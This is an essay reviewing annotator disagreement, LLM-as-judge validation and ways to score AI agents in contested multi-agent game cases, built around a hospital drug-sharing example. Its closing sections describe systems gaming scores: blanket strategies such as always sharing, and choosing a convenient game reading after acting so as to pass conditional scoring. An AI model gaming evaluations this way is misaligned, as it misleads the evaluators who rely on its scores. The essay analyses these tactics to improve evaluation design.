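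In other cases, annotators are each consistent but still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, including some identical pairs meant to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. When they later rated some pairs again in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different annotators' ratings of form correlated fairly well, at 0.69, but their ratings of meaning correlated at only 0.45. The annotators may have had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

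Written reasons can show more than repetition if they come from the person who chose the label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out that in one well-known dataset, some people chose the labels and others wrote the explanations. Someone who explains another person's label can only guess at the original reason.

For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. Annotators could choose several labels for one pair. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

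In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that such inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars. The annotator later rejected that explanation, presumably because a low minimum doesn't limit the maximum, but two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. The label therefore counts as an error if its author decides, but as valid if the other annotators vote.

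The authors judged that 37.6 percent of the pairs contained at least one error. Removing the erroneous labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two annotators. Removing instead the labels that most other annotators rejected raised it to 0.69. Part of that increase is automatic, because deleting unpopular labels leaves the more popular ones. The pairs still had an average of 1.28 different labels, so mistakes explained much of the disagreement but not all of it.

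This method can miss a mistake that someone makes twice. An annotator might also withdraw a defensible label after reading three explanations for a different one. But the method would suit the hospital case. If a pharmacist labels the case Deadlock because "both hospitals kept their drugs," they might notice on a second look that this reason doesn't distinguish Deadlock from a Prisoner's Dilemma. If their reason is that both hospitals have patients halfway through treatment, it supports the label.

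### Experts and crowd workers

A majority label also depends on whom the researchers hired. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so there was often no majority. Experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 percent of comparisons, depending on the rule for breaking ties.

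Jha avoided this problem by looking only at the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2 percent, and in the remaining disagreements one group saw a tie. In a second dataset, where a benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged the same items, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5 percent and named opposite winners on 8.5 percent.

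Two people can agree by chance, and with only two annotators per group, the data can't show how often two pairs of crowd workers would contradict each other in the same way. So we can't attribute the whole 23.6 percent to expertise. But the result does show that unanimity in a small panel is weak evidence that only one answer is reasonable.

The ranking of the six models was the same whichever group's labels Jha used, but it could have changed. Switching groups changed the gap between two models' win rates by an amount with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, or 0.31 standard deviations, so they had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range, there would be an 86 percent chance of at least one changing position, and that with twenty a change would be almost certain.

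A stable ranking also doesn't help a developer who needs the individual labels, for example to check whether its system handled a particular hospital case correctly or to train the system on each verdict. Errors in the labels can matter for both purposes even if they cancel out in an average.

Jha then compared three LLM judges with the two groups. All three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because companies train models mostly on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha had no data to test this. Swapping the order of the two answers also reversed the judges' preferences on 24 to 45 percent of items. A claim that an LLM judge agrees with people 80 percent of the time therefore means little unless the evaluators say which people they mean and how they presented the items to the judge.

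### Can an LLM judge be better than people?

When people disagree about how to rate an item, LLM judges can appear to outperform them because of how researchers combine the human ratings. Suppose three people rate a text 2, 3 and 4, and an LLM judge rates it 3. The judge matches the median exactly, although no two of the people agree. If researchers compared the judge with the median but compared the people with each other, the judge would look better than all of them, but the median is easier to match than another person's rating.

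He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied this effect in software engineering. In one dataset, six people had rated how well 400 short messages explained the reason for a change to some code. He and colleagues called a message contested if the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4, which was true of half of them. On those messages, Krippendorff's alpha was:

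| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.63 |
| The six people with each other | 0.40 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

The first two rows suggest that GPT-4 is far better than a typical person. The third row is what He and colleagues call a matched human baseline, because the person is also scored against a median. Against that baseline, GPT-4's lead shrinks to 0.06, which is small enough to be chance.

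Choosing contested items can also make an outside judge look better than the human raters. An item counts as contested when its raters disagree, perhaps because one was careless. Selecting such items lowers the measured agreement among those raters but doesn't penalize a judge who had no part in the selection. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues took summaries of computer code with three human ratings each, used two to pick out the contested summaries, and treated the third as the judge's. This human "judge" appeared to beat the others by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30.

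Across all items, the best judge from each of the three original studies scored below the matched human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement, and keeping people involved in reviewing the contested ones. If a company found its model closer to the median pharmacist than the pharmacists were to each other, that would not show that the model understands shortages better than they do.

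Very low human agreement also causes problems. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a margin. The margin is a tenth of the existing disagreement, so it grows as human agreement falls. If human agreement is 0.3, the margin is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

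A model that answers at random should fail the test. When it replaces one of three annotators, only one of the three pairs is still fully human, so overall agreement drops to about a third of what it was. If human agreement starts at 0.3, the loss is 0.2, well above the margin. But if it starts at 0.06, the loss is 0.04 and the margin is 0.094, so the random model can pass. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random models began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

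Evaluators who deliberately collect contested games may fall below that level. If they do, an LLM judge's passing the test is very weak evidence in its favor, because the human labels it would replace may have contained hardly any shared information.

An LLM can also pass with the whole panel while matching some of its members poorly. Omar and colleagues found that four LLMs passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations when they pooled all the annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. An LLM judge could similarly pass by following the majority of pharmacists, even if a minority had good reasons to read a case as Deadlock.

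### Objections to perspectivism

Treating disagreement as information can lead researchers to mistake errors for viewpoints, and the errors that Weber-Genzel and colleagues found are good evidence for this concern. They argue that researchers can remove errors and still keep legitimate variation, and their procedure shows one way to do it.

It isn't always easy to tell an annotator's error from a legitimate difference in judgment. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement on whether a text expressed stigma fell from 62 to 39 percent when a new annotator joined. The newcomer saw stigma in 67 percent of the texts, compared with 30 and 25 percent for the two returning annotators. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, or the other two may have grown used to each other's narrow definition. Aroyo and Welty would label an annotator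 low quality for consistently disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agreeing with any other individual. That rule would remove careless workers, but it could also remove the only person who knew the subject.

The evidence from annotation supports the view that some questions have several defensible answers and that a majority vote hides which questions those are. Some perspectivists also claim too much. Aroyo and Welty write that outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus, but a hundred pharmacists can agree that doses survived a journey and be wrong.

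Another objection is that perspectivism makes systems harder to compare, because a single right label gives each one a simple accuracy score. Xu and Jurgens accept that keeping several perspectives requires more annotation and computing, and raises the question of whose perspectives to keep. Storing individual labels partly answers the objection, because researchers can still compute a majority from them later or score a system against the share of annotators who chose each answer. They can't recover individual labels from a majority. Jha had to leave out one dataset because it contained only combined scores.

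Technical methods can't settle whose perspectives to keep. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues discuss this in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) as one of the normative problems that perspectivists still have to address. Xu and Jurgens also warn against predicting a person's answer from their demographic group, which can turn a method for including minorities into a way of stereotyping them.

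### From ordinary labels to games

Evaluators can adopt several of these practices for games with little change. They can keep each judge's reading, describe who the judges were, ask judges to explain their readings, and show them some cases again after a delay.

But few adults could tell Chicken from Deadlock without training, whereas most can say whether one sentence follows from another. In Devetag and Warglien's experiment, only 51 percent of the students represented the Prisoner's Dilemma correctly, even after being told both players' rankings. If evaluators followed Aroyo and Welty's advice to keep instructions short, much of the resulting disagreement would probably come from confusion about definitions.

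Training can also make annotators agree for reasons unrelated to the cases themselves. If a teacher always illustrates the Prisoner's Dilemma with an arms race, the trainees may give every arms race that label. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people learning to recognize techniques of social influence, annotators labeled the same texts before and after the main work. Evaluators could have annotators label the same game situations before and after training, then check whether it changed only the readings based on a misunderstanding.

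A game label also combines several judgments. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock differ in one of the six comparisons between outcomes, while Chicken and the Stag Hunt differ in two. Ordinary kappa treats either pair as complete disagreement. It also treats two judges who both say Stag Hunt as agreeing, even if one means a game between the purchasing agents and the other means a game between the hospitals. It would be more informative to measure agreement separately on the players, their options, what they know, how often they meet and each comparison of payoffs.

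Some of these parts depend on others. The stigma researchers compared annotators' labels for types of stigma only on texts that all of them had marked as stigmatizing, because a text without stigma has no type to label. Similarly, comparing the payoffs two judges assign makes sense only if they have the same players and options in mind. This restriction may leave few cases to compare, as it did for the stigma researchers, who were left with 19 texts.

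Finally, evaluators in a multi-agent evaluation label the game only as a step toward judging the system's behavior, whereas in natural language inference the label is what a system has to get right. Agreement about the game can therefore differ widely from agreement about the behavior.

Suppose an AI system kept the drug in all 100 shortage cases. Keeping is the best reply in both games, so if the two pharmacists judged the system by whether it chose the best reply, they would give the same verdict every time, even though kappa for their readings of the game is only 0.57. (Kappa for the verdicts would be undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100 percent and the formula would divide zero by zero.) If they judged by joint welfare instead, each of their 20 disagreements about the game would also be a disagreement about whether the system was right.

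Knowing what the system did can also influence the label. A pharmacist who already knows that the system kept the drug, and thinks that was sensible, may be more inclined to label the situation Deadlock.

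## What should judges be asked, and whose reading should count?

Evaluators can ask judges which game a situation is before revealing what the AI system did, so that the system's choice doesn't influence the label. They still have to decide how to word the question and whom to ask, and either decision can change which game gets the most votes.

### One answer or every reasonable answer

Suppose ten pharmacists study the hospital case. Six find both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt reasonable, three accept only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one accepts only the Stag Hunt. If the form allows only one answer, the six have to pick. If they all pick the Prisoner's Dilemma, it wins 9 to 1, and an evaluator would probably consider the matter settled. If they all pick the Stag Hunt, it wins 7 to 3. The pharmacists hold the same views in both cases, since nine find the Prisoner's Dilemma reasonable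 and seven find the Stag Hunt reasonable.

Judges can be asked for a single answer, which is called forced choice, or for every answer they consider reasonable, which is called a response set. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong when evaluators use forced choice under rating indeterminacy, their term for when a question has more than one defensible answer. For example, raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long chatbot answer is more helpful than a short one.

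An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models how a forced choice comes about. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains the answers they would consistently accept if they worked carefully. Because people make mistakes, the set they report may be different. When forced, they pick one answer from it. In symbols,

forced-choice shares = F × E × (shares of stable response sets)

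where E is a table of the probabilities of each mistake and F is a table of the probabilities of each pick.

Suppose 100 judges are divided in the same proportions as the ten pharmacists, and a tenth of those who would accept both games overlook the Stag Hunt:

| | Both games | Only the Prisoner's Dilemma | Only the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable response sets | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Reported response sets | 54 | 36 | 10 |

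If a share f of the 54 pick the Prisoner's Dilemma when forced to choose, it gets 36 + 54f votes, anywhere from 36 to 90. An evaluator who has only the forced choices can't work out the response sets without knowing f, and the simplest way to learn f is to ask some of the judges both questions.

The model assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and choose between reasonable answers with the same probabilities, which is doubtful for games. Economists who have taught the Prisoner's Dilemma for years might pick it whenever it fits, while hospital managers who build partnerships every day might pick the Stag Hunt. Most raters in one group could then choose a different game from most raters in the other, even if the two groups' response sets were identical.

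Forced choice can also make evaluators choose the wrong LLM judge. Suppose one model accepts both games but picks the Stag Hunt when forced to choose, and another accepts only the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the six pharmacists who accept both games pick the Prisoner's Dilemma when forced, the first model matches one pharmacist out of ten and the second matches nine. But when everyone can select every game they accept, the first model matches six pharmacists and the second matches three.

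Guerdan and colleagues found that, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the usual forced-choice method selected LLM judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected using response sets. (An earlier version of the paper reported 34 percent, from one task and five models.) They measured performance on tasks that evaluators give LLM judges, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many are toxic.

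For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option can capture the same information as a response set if raters always use it when both answers are reasonable. With six games, a single-choice question would need 63 options to cover every possible response set, so it is easier to let judges tick every game they find reasonable.

Response sets have their own weakness, because judges can interpret "reasonable" in several ways. A pharmacist may tick two games because they don't know which is right, think both are right for different purposes, or can imagine a colleague disagreeing. A lenient judge may tick everything. Evaluators should explain what a tick means, and ask anyone who ticks two games what would make them choose one over the other.

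### Asking for the parts of the game

An evaluator could ask judges to rank the four outcomes for each hospital, say how long the hospitals will keep dealing with each other, and list everyone the decision affects. The evaluator can then work out which game fits their answers, so the judges don't have to name one.

Suppose the ten pharmacists answer these questions. The six who accepted both games rank the outcomes of a single night as T, R, P, S. They also ticked the Stag Hunt because they think the shortage will probably last for months, and they were considering those future nights too. The one who accepted only the Stag Hunt thinks that each agent would rather share than take the other hospital's drug for nothing. So the seven ticked the Stag Hunt for two different reasons. News about the drug's supply could change the minds of the six, but the seventh would need to learn something about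 the agents.

This method also lets more people take part. A patient at the small clinic may never have heard of Chicken but can say what would happen if the clinic could no longer borrow doses.

The drawback is that judges have more questions to answer and so more chances to disagree. If two judges agree on each of five parts 90 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all five only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). This would make their readings look less reliable than answers to a single question. But evaluators need agreement only on the parts that affect the verdict.

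The format should also be the same for everyone, since Steinmann's participants drew more competitive games in payoff tables than in written rankings.

### Two colleges watch one film

Careful wording can't prevent all disagreement, because people who answer the same questions about the same events may still see them differently. In November 1951, Dartmouth's football team lost a rough game at Princeton. Princeton's star player left with a broken nose, a Dartmouth player left with a broken leg, and students argued about the game for weeks. In *They Saw a Game*, Hastorf and Cantril surveyed 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students a week after the game.

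At Princeton, 93 percent of the students called the game "rough and dirty," compared with 42 percent at Dartmouth. The form offered "clean and fair" as the alternative, but 39 percent of the Dartmouth students wrote in "rough and fair." If the form had not allowed write-in answers, the researchers would have missed one of the main views at Dartmouth.

Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to other groups at the two colleges and asked them to mark every violation of the rules. On average, the viewers counted:

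| Viewers | Violations by Dartmouth | Violations by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 49 Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Both groups of students counted about the same number of violations by Princeton but disagreed about how many Dartmouth committed, so the Princeton students weren't simply stricter. One Dartmouth graduate who saw the film couldn't find the violations he had heard about, and sent a telegram asking for the missing part. Rauner Library (2024), which holds the telegram, identifies him as Norris Williamson, who was planning to show the film to other graduates in Denver.

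Two groups can disagree sincerely while one of them is closer to the truth, so Hastorf and Cantril went too far when they concluded that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe. The referees penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which fits the Princeton students' counts better, although yards aren't the same as violations. The study had no neutral viewers, so we can't tell how much Dartmouth's students overlooked and how much Princeton's exaggerated. Princeton's students also watched the film about a month later than Dartmouth's, so they had more time to hear accusations.

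### A video that was supposed to speak for itself

A larger study used a video that a court had already relied on to decide a case. In 2001, police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for driving 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Harris fled, and after a chase of about seven minutes Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed Harris's car. The crash left Harris paralyzed from the neck down.

Harris sued, and in 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled for Scott by eight votes to one. The majority held that the case did not need to go to a jury, because no reasonable jury could watch the police video and believe Harris's account. They posted the video online so that anyone could check. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought the same video supported the lower courts' finding that Harris had stayed in control of the car.

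In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to about 1,350 American adults. They asked how dangerous Harris's driving was to the public and to the police, whether the chase was worth the risk, who was more at fault, and whether the danger justified ramming the car.

About 75 percent of the viewers thought ramming the car was justified, and 74 percent blamed Harris more than the police. But 45 percent thought the police should have let Harris go and arrested him later. Since 75 and 45 add up to 120, at least a fifth of the viewers must have believed both that the ramming was justified and that the chase should not have happened. If the researchers had asked only about the ramming, they would have counted these people as simply agreeing with the Court.

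Opinions also differed between groups. On a six-point scale of agreement that the ramming was justified, white viewers averaged 4.55 and Black viewers 3.51. Democrats, liberals and people with egalitarian values were also less likely to agree with the Court, while men and women differed only slightly. But the groups overlapped. Black viewers' average was almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so as a group they were divided or unsure. They also made up only about 6 percent of the sample, or roughly 80 people.

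Kahan and colleagues attribute much of the division to people's tendency to see facts in ways that support their own group. They also expected experience to matter. Someone who has had bad encounters with the police may be biased against them, or may know something about police behavior that other viewers don't, and we can't tell which from the group averages.

The study doesn't show what a jury would have decided. The viewers heard no lawyers and didn't discuss the case, and Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers' arguments or discussion could have changed the viewers' minds. For games, evaluators could test the effect of discussion by collecting each judge's reading before and after it.

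A small panel can easily miss this kind of division. If 75 percent of people hold one view, three people chosen at random will all hold it 42 percent of the time. An evaluator who asked only those three would have no sign that a quarter of the public disagreed. With ten people, the chance of missing the minority falls to about 6 percent. This is true only if the evaluator draws them from the whole population, because ten people from one college might all agree.

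Kahan and colleagues think the Court's decision might be defensible, but not its claim that only one view was reasonable. The justices could have argued that different juries would reach inconsistent verdicts, that allowing such lawsuits would make policing harder, or that legislatures should make the rules for car chases. They could have made any of these arguments without calling the minority unreasonable, which Kahan and colleagues believe makes people less willing to accept the law as legitimate. An evaluator can similarly choose one reading of a case for practical reasons and still admit that competent people read it differently.

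### Choosing a jury openly

Every panel gives some people's views more weight than others', even if the evaluator hires whoever is available and takes a majority vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to choose openly whose views get more weight. It uses a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. With the ratings reduced to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time.

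Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a new comment, using the comment's text, the rater's earlier ratings, and personal details such as gender, race and political views. A developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws many juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages. It can also report how many juries would have decided differently and find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the decision.

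The makeup of a jury can change its decision. In the hospital case, suppose a jury of twelve votes on whether the small clinic should count as a player. A quarter of pharmacists think it should, and so does everyone who works at the clinic. A jury of nine pharmacists and three clinic workers would be expected to give 5.25 votes to including the clinic, which is less than half. Replacing two of the pharmacists with clinic workers raises the expected number to 6.75, which is more than half.

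When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset's usual mix of raters. Their juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. This shows that the choice of panel matters, but not that the new classifications were better. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that ignores differences between raters.

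Predicted jurors can't discuss a case or notice something new in it. The method also needs a lot of data. Each person in the toxicity dataset had rated at least 20 comments, and few evaluators will have that many game readings from each judge. For those who do, it would make more sense to predict how judges rank the outcomes than which game they name, because names like Chicken and Deadlock can't be averaged.

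Newer methods handle differences between groups in other ways. NUTMEG (Xu and Jurgens, 2025) estimates each annotator's competence but infers a separate answer for each demographic group, so it need not treat a minority view as incompetence. DEM-MoE (2026) models how combinations of characteristics affect people's labels, since a young woman's judgments may not be predictable from the averages for young people and for women. Another 2025 method generates a small add-on to the language model for each annotator, which makes it practical to model more people.

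A developer could misuse any of these methods by trying different juries until one approved of its system. Gordon and colleagues present jury learning as progress when its user means well. Evaluators who want others to trust their results should choose the panel before seeing how any system performs, and publish its membership.

### Experts or a representative panel

The best argument for relying on experts is that many questions about a game have right answers. Xu and Jurgens warn that majority voting can miss those answers on complex tasks, where non-experts may outnumber the experts. For example, a panel voting on whether the doses would survive the journey might include only one pharmacist.

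But expertise in one part of the problem doesn't carry over to the others. A game theorist can tell Chicken from Deadlock but may know nothing about chemotherapy. People may have relevant expertise without professional credentials. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community members and academic annotators labeled gang-related language differently, presumably because the community members knew how people around them used it. And experts often disagree. In one study that Gordon and colleagues mention, three professional fact-checkers were unanimous about only half of the web pages they examined.

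The case for a representative panel is strongest when judges have to decide whose interests count. Pharmacists know more about drugs than clinic patients do, but that doesn't give them a better claim to decide whether the patients' losses should count. People who bear the consequences may also notice effects that others would miss. Gordon and colleagues give the example of online harassment, where women and Black people are common targets and might deserve more seats on a jury.

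Deciding what a panel should represent is harder. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic characteristics don't consistently explain how people label less socially charged material, and that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. In the hospital case, including people from the large hospital, the small hospital and the clinic probably matters more than matching the population's ages. But these people have a stake in the outcome, and the Dartmouth and Princeton students show how much that can affect what people see.

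Evaluators don't have to choose one panel for everything if they ask about the parts of the game separately:

| Question about the hospital case | Who should answer | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Would the doses survive the journey? | Pharmacists | They may be thinking of a different drug or journey |
| How does each agent rank the outcomes? | The two agents, each about themselves | They may want to look generous |
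| How long will the hospitals need each other? | People who manage drug supplies | They may be too confident in their forecasts |
| Who else would lose or gain? | The clinic, its patients and others affected | They may overstate their losses |
| Which game do these answers describe? | Game theorists | They may force the answers into a familiar game |
| Whose losses should count? | A panel that includes the affected groups | The people who choose the panel may decide the result |

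Asking the agents about each other is also useful, because what Hospital A's agent believes about B helps explain A's choice, even if the belief is wrong. But A's agent is a poor source on what B wants, as the superpowers may have been about each other during the Cold War.

The last question in the table is the hardest to delegate. If the pharmacists all say that the clinic's losses shouldn't count and the clinic's patients all say that they should, the vote total depends only on how many of each group the evaluator invited. Reporting the two groups' answers separately would be more honest.

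## How can a contested case be scored?

Even a carefully chosen panel can disagree, and the evaluators must then turn its answers into a score. Suppose ten judges read the hospital case, and five call it a Prisoner's Dilemma, three a Stag Hunt and two Deadlock. The AI system acting for Hospital A shared its reserve. If the evaluators judge by joint welfare, sharing is correct in a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt but not in Deadlock, so the system's choice is correct under eight of the ten readings.

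### Six rules for one choice

Many evaluators would score the case by the most common reading alone. Here that is the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the system gets full credit. But the most common reading can lead to a verdict that most of the judges' readings don't support. If four judges had said Deadlock, three Prisoner's Dilemma and three Stag Hunt, this rule would make sharing incorrect, although six of the ten readings support it. Evaluators can avoid this by working out the verdict that follows from each judge's reading and counting verdicts instead of readings.

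Evaluators could also drop contested cases. This keeps disputed answers out of the scores but can hide large differences between systems. Suppose a test has 60 clear cases and 40 that divide the judges eight to two. System X gets 57 of the clear cases right and sides with the two judges in every contested case. System Y gets 54 right and always sides with the eight. If the evaluators drop the contested cases, X scores 95 percent and Y 90 percent. If they keep them and give each answer credit equal to the share of judges who support it, X scores 65 percent and Y 86 percent.

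Credit by share of judges gives the system 0.8 in the hospital case. Medical schools have long used a version of this rule in the script concordance test. Students read about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then learn a new fact and rate how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 to +2. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* explains that students get full credit for the experts' most common answer, partial credit for other answers that some experts chose, and nothing for answers no expert chose. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a benchmark of 750 such questions for language models. *ER-Reason* (2025) also tests language models with questions of this type, but a third physician settles any disagreement between two others, so there is a single answer key.

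If an answer's credit is the number of people who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common answer, sharing gets 1 in the hospital case and keeping gets 2/8, or 0.25. This makes full credit available on every case. If credit is instead the fraction of all respondents who chose the answer, no system can get more than 0.8 here, so adding contested cases to a test lowers the highest possible score.

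A more permissive rule accepts any behavior supported by a reading that enough judges chose. If the cutoff is 20 percent of the judges, all three readings count, and the system passes whether it shares or keeps, because Deadlock supports keeping and the other two support sharing. If the cutoff is 30 percent, Deadlock no longer counts and only sharing passes. If the cutoff is above 50 percent, no reading counts and nothing passes, even though 80 percent of the judges' readings support sharing. Guerdan and colleagues use a similar cutoff for the share of raters who call a text toxic, and they regard its value as a policy decision.

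The result can also depend on who is on the panel. If 20 percent of all qualified judges would say Deadlock, a random panel of ten would include at least two of them 62 percent of the time. With a threshold of 20 percent, keeping would therefore pass with 62 percent of such panels and fail with the other 38 percent.

Evaluators can report a separate score for each reading instead of combining them. The system was right if the case is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, and wrong if it is Deadlock. Over a whole test, such scores might show that a system handles problems of trust well but cooperates even when it isn't worthwhile. However, someone choosing between two systems could end up with three rankings that don't all agree. Xu and Jurgens found a similar limitation in research that reports results by demographic group, where separate figures show differences but don't settle what would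 be fair.

The strictest rule takes the worst score across the readings, which is zero here. Keeping would also have scored zero, because eight readings oppose it. If every verdict is either right or wrong, this rule gives every system zero whenever the judges' verdicts conflict. The rule is more useful if evaluators measure how much each choice could lower the total payoff. Suppose Hospital B shares. With the payoffs given earlier, A's sharing would lower the total by 3 in Deadlock and by nothing in the other two games. A's keeping would lower it by 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by 7 in the Stag Hunt. The worst loss is therefore 3 for sharing and 7 for keeping, assuming a unit of payoff matters equally in all three games.

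Larger panels make a low score more likely under this rule, because a single odd reading can lower the score. If one judge in a hundred would misread the case, a panel of ten includes such a judge about 10 percent of the time, and a panel of 100 about 63 percent of the time. Some judges also dissent much more readily than others, so a lone dissent is more informative when it comes from someone who rarely dissents. In Pastor and Oostdijk's (2026) *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, five people labeled tweets that might contain an argument with an unstated step. When the other four agreed, one annotator voted against them 16.5 percent of the time and another only 1.4 percent.

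### The same choice under best reply

Scoring the system's action by whether it was the best reply requires an assumption about what Hospital B does. The action is a best reply only if B shares, and then only under the three Stag Hunt readings.

| Rule | Joint welfare | Best reply if B shares | Best reply if B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common reading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop cases with more than one reading | No score | No score | No score |
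| Share of judges | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Accept any reading with at least 30% support | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate scores (Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Deadlock) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Worst score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B keeps, the judges disagree about the game, but sharing is incorrect under all ten readings. Dropping the case would discard a clear result, so evaluators who drop contested cases should drop only those with conflicting verdicts.

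If B shares, the system passes at a threshold of 30 percent, where the Stag Hunt barely qualifies, but fails at 40 percent, where only the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies.

### Scoring well without understanding the case

Giving each answer credit according to the share of judges who chose it encourages systems to side with the larger group. Custers (2018) notes in *The script concordance test* that students lose points on this medical test when they side with a minority of experts. The penalty is reasonable if the minority is mistaken, but the two judges who said Deadlock may be the only ones who know that moving the drug would ruin it.

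A system may also score well while ignoring the case. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated what a student would score on three of these medical tests by answering 0 ("no effect") to every question. On a radiation oncology test, the score was 52.2, slightly above the medical students' average of 51.6 but far below the residents' average of 71.2. This strategy worked less well on the other two tests, and Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real students had used it.

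The equivalent in games is to share every time. In a test made up of Stag Hunts and ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas, a system that always shared would get a perfect score for joint welfare. Lubarsky and colleagues found that the oncology test could be fixed by limiting the share of questions for which the experts' most common answer was 0. When that share was below 7 percent, always answering 0 scored below a common pass mark of two standard deviations under the average. Evaluators could similarly add games in which keeping is correct. They could also publish the scores for always sharing and always keeping next to those of real systems.

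Changing the mix of cases has drawbacks. The medical test would lose questions that check whether a student can recognize an irrelevant fact, and a test full of Deadlocks might not resemble the situations a system will face.

A system can also avoid visible mistakes by declining to choose, though in the hospital case declining has the same effect as keeping the drug. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) tested seven models as assistants in ten fictional local disputes, such as where to put a shelter. When users openly asked for a message that made everyone seem to agree already, Claude Haiku refused or redirected the request every time and got the best possible score for avoiding manipulation. When users asked only for a sharper message that gave the opposition less space, its manipulation score was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.0 for ordinary advocacy.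 The scores came from an LLM judge and cover only ten scenarios, but they show why evaluators should report refusals separately.

### Scoring a system against its own reading

Conditional scoring, unlike these six rules, takes into account which game the system thought it was in. The system states its reading, judges rate whether that reading is defensible, and evaluators check whether the action is correct in the stated game. If the standard is joint welfare, a system that says the game is Prisoner's Dilemma and shares will pass, while one that says it is Deadlock and shares will fail, because sharing is a mistake in the game it named.

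Judges may find a reading defensible without choosing it. Suppose two of ten judges choose Deadlock, and four of the other eight think it is reasonable. Six of the ten then accept it. If evaluators require half the judges to accept a reading, a system that says Deadlock and keeps the drug passes under conditional scoring. Credit by share of judges would give it only 0.2. Conditional scoring is therefore fairer to a system that has good reasons for an unusual view.

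People can rate other people's readings in this way, as the annotators of VariErr NLI did with each other's explanations. Similarly, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, asked 209 students to write out their reasoning on the medical test and compared it with the experts'. This let them distinguish students who earned credit by reasoning correctly from those who reasoned badly and happened to pick a good answer.

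The main weakness of conditional scoring is that a system can act first and choose a convenient reading afterward. If the standard is joint welfare, sharing is justified in a Prisoner's Dilemma and keeping is justified in Deadlock. If the judges accept both readings, a system can toss a coin to decide whether to share or keep, name whichever game justifies the result, and pass every time. If it had to name the game first, it would pass only half the time.

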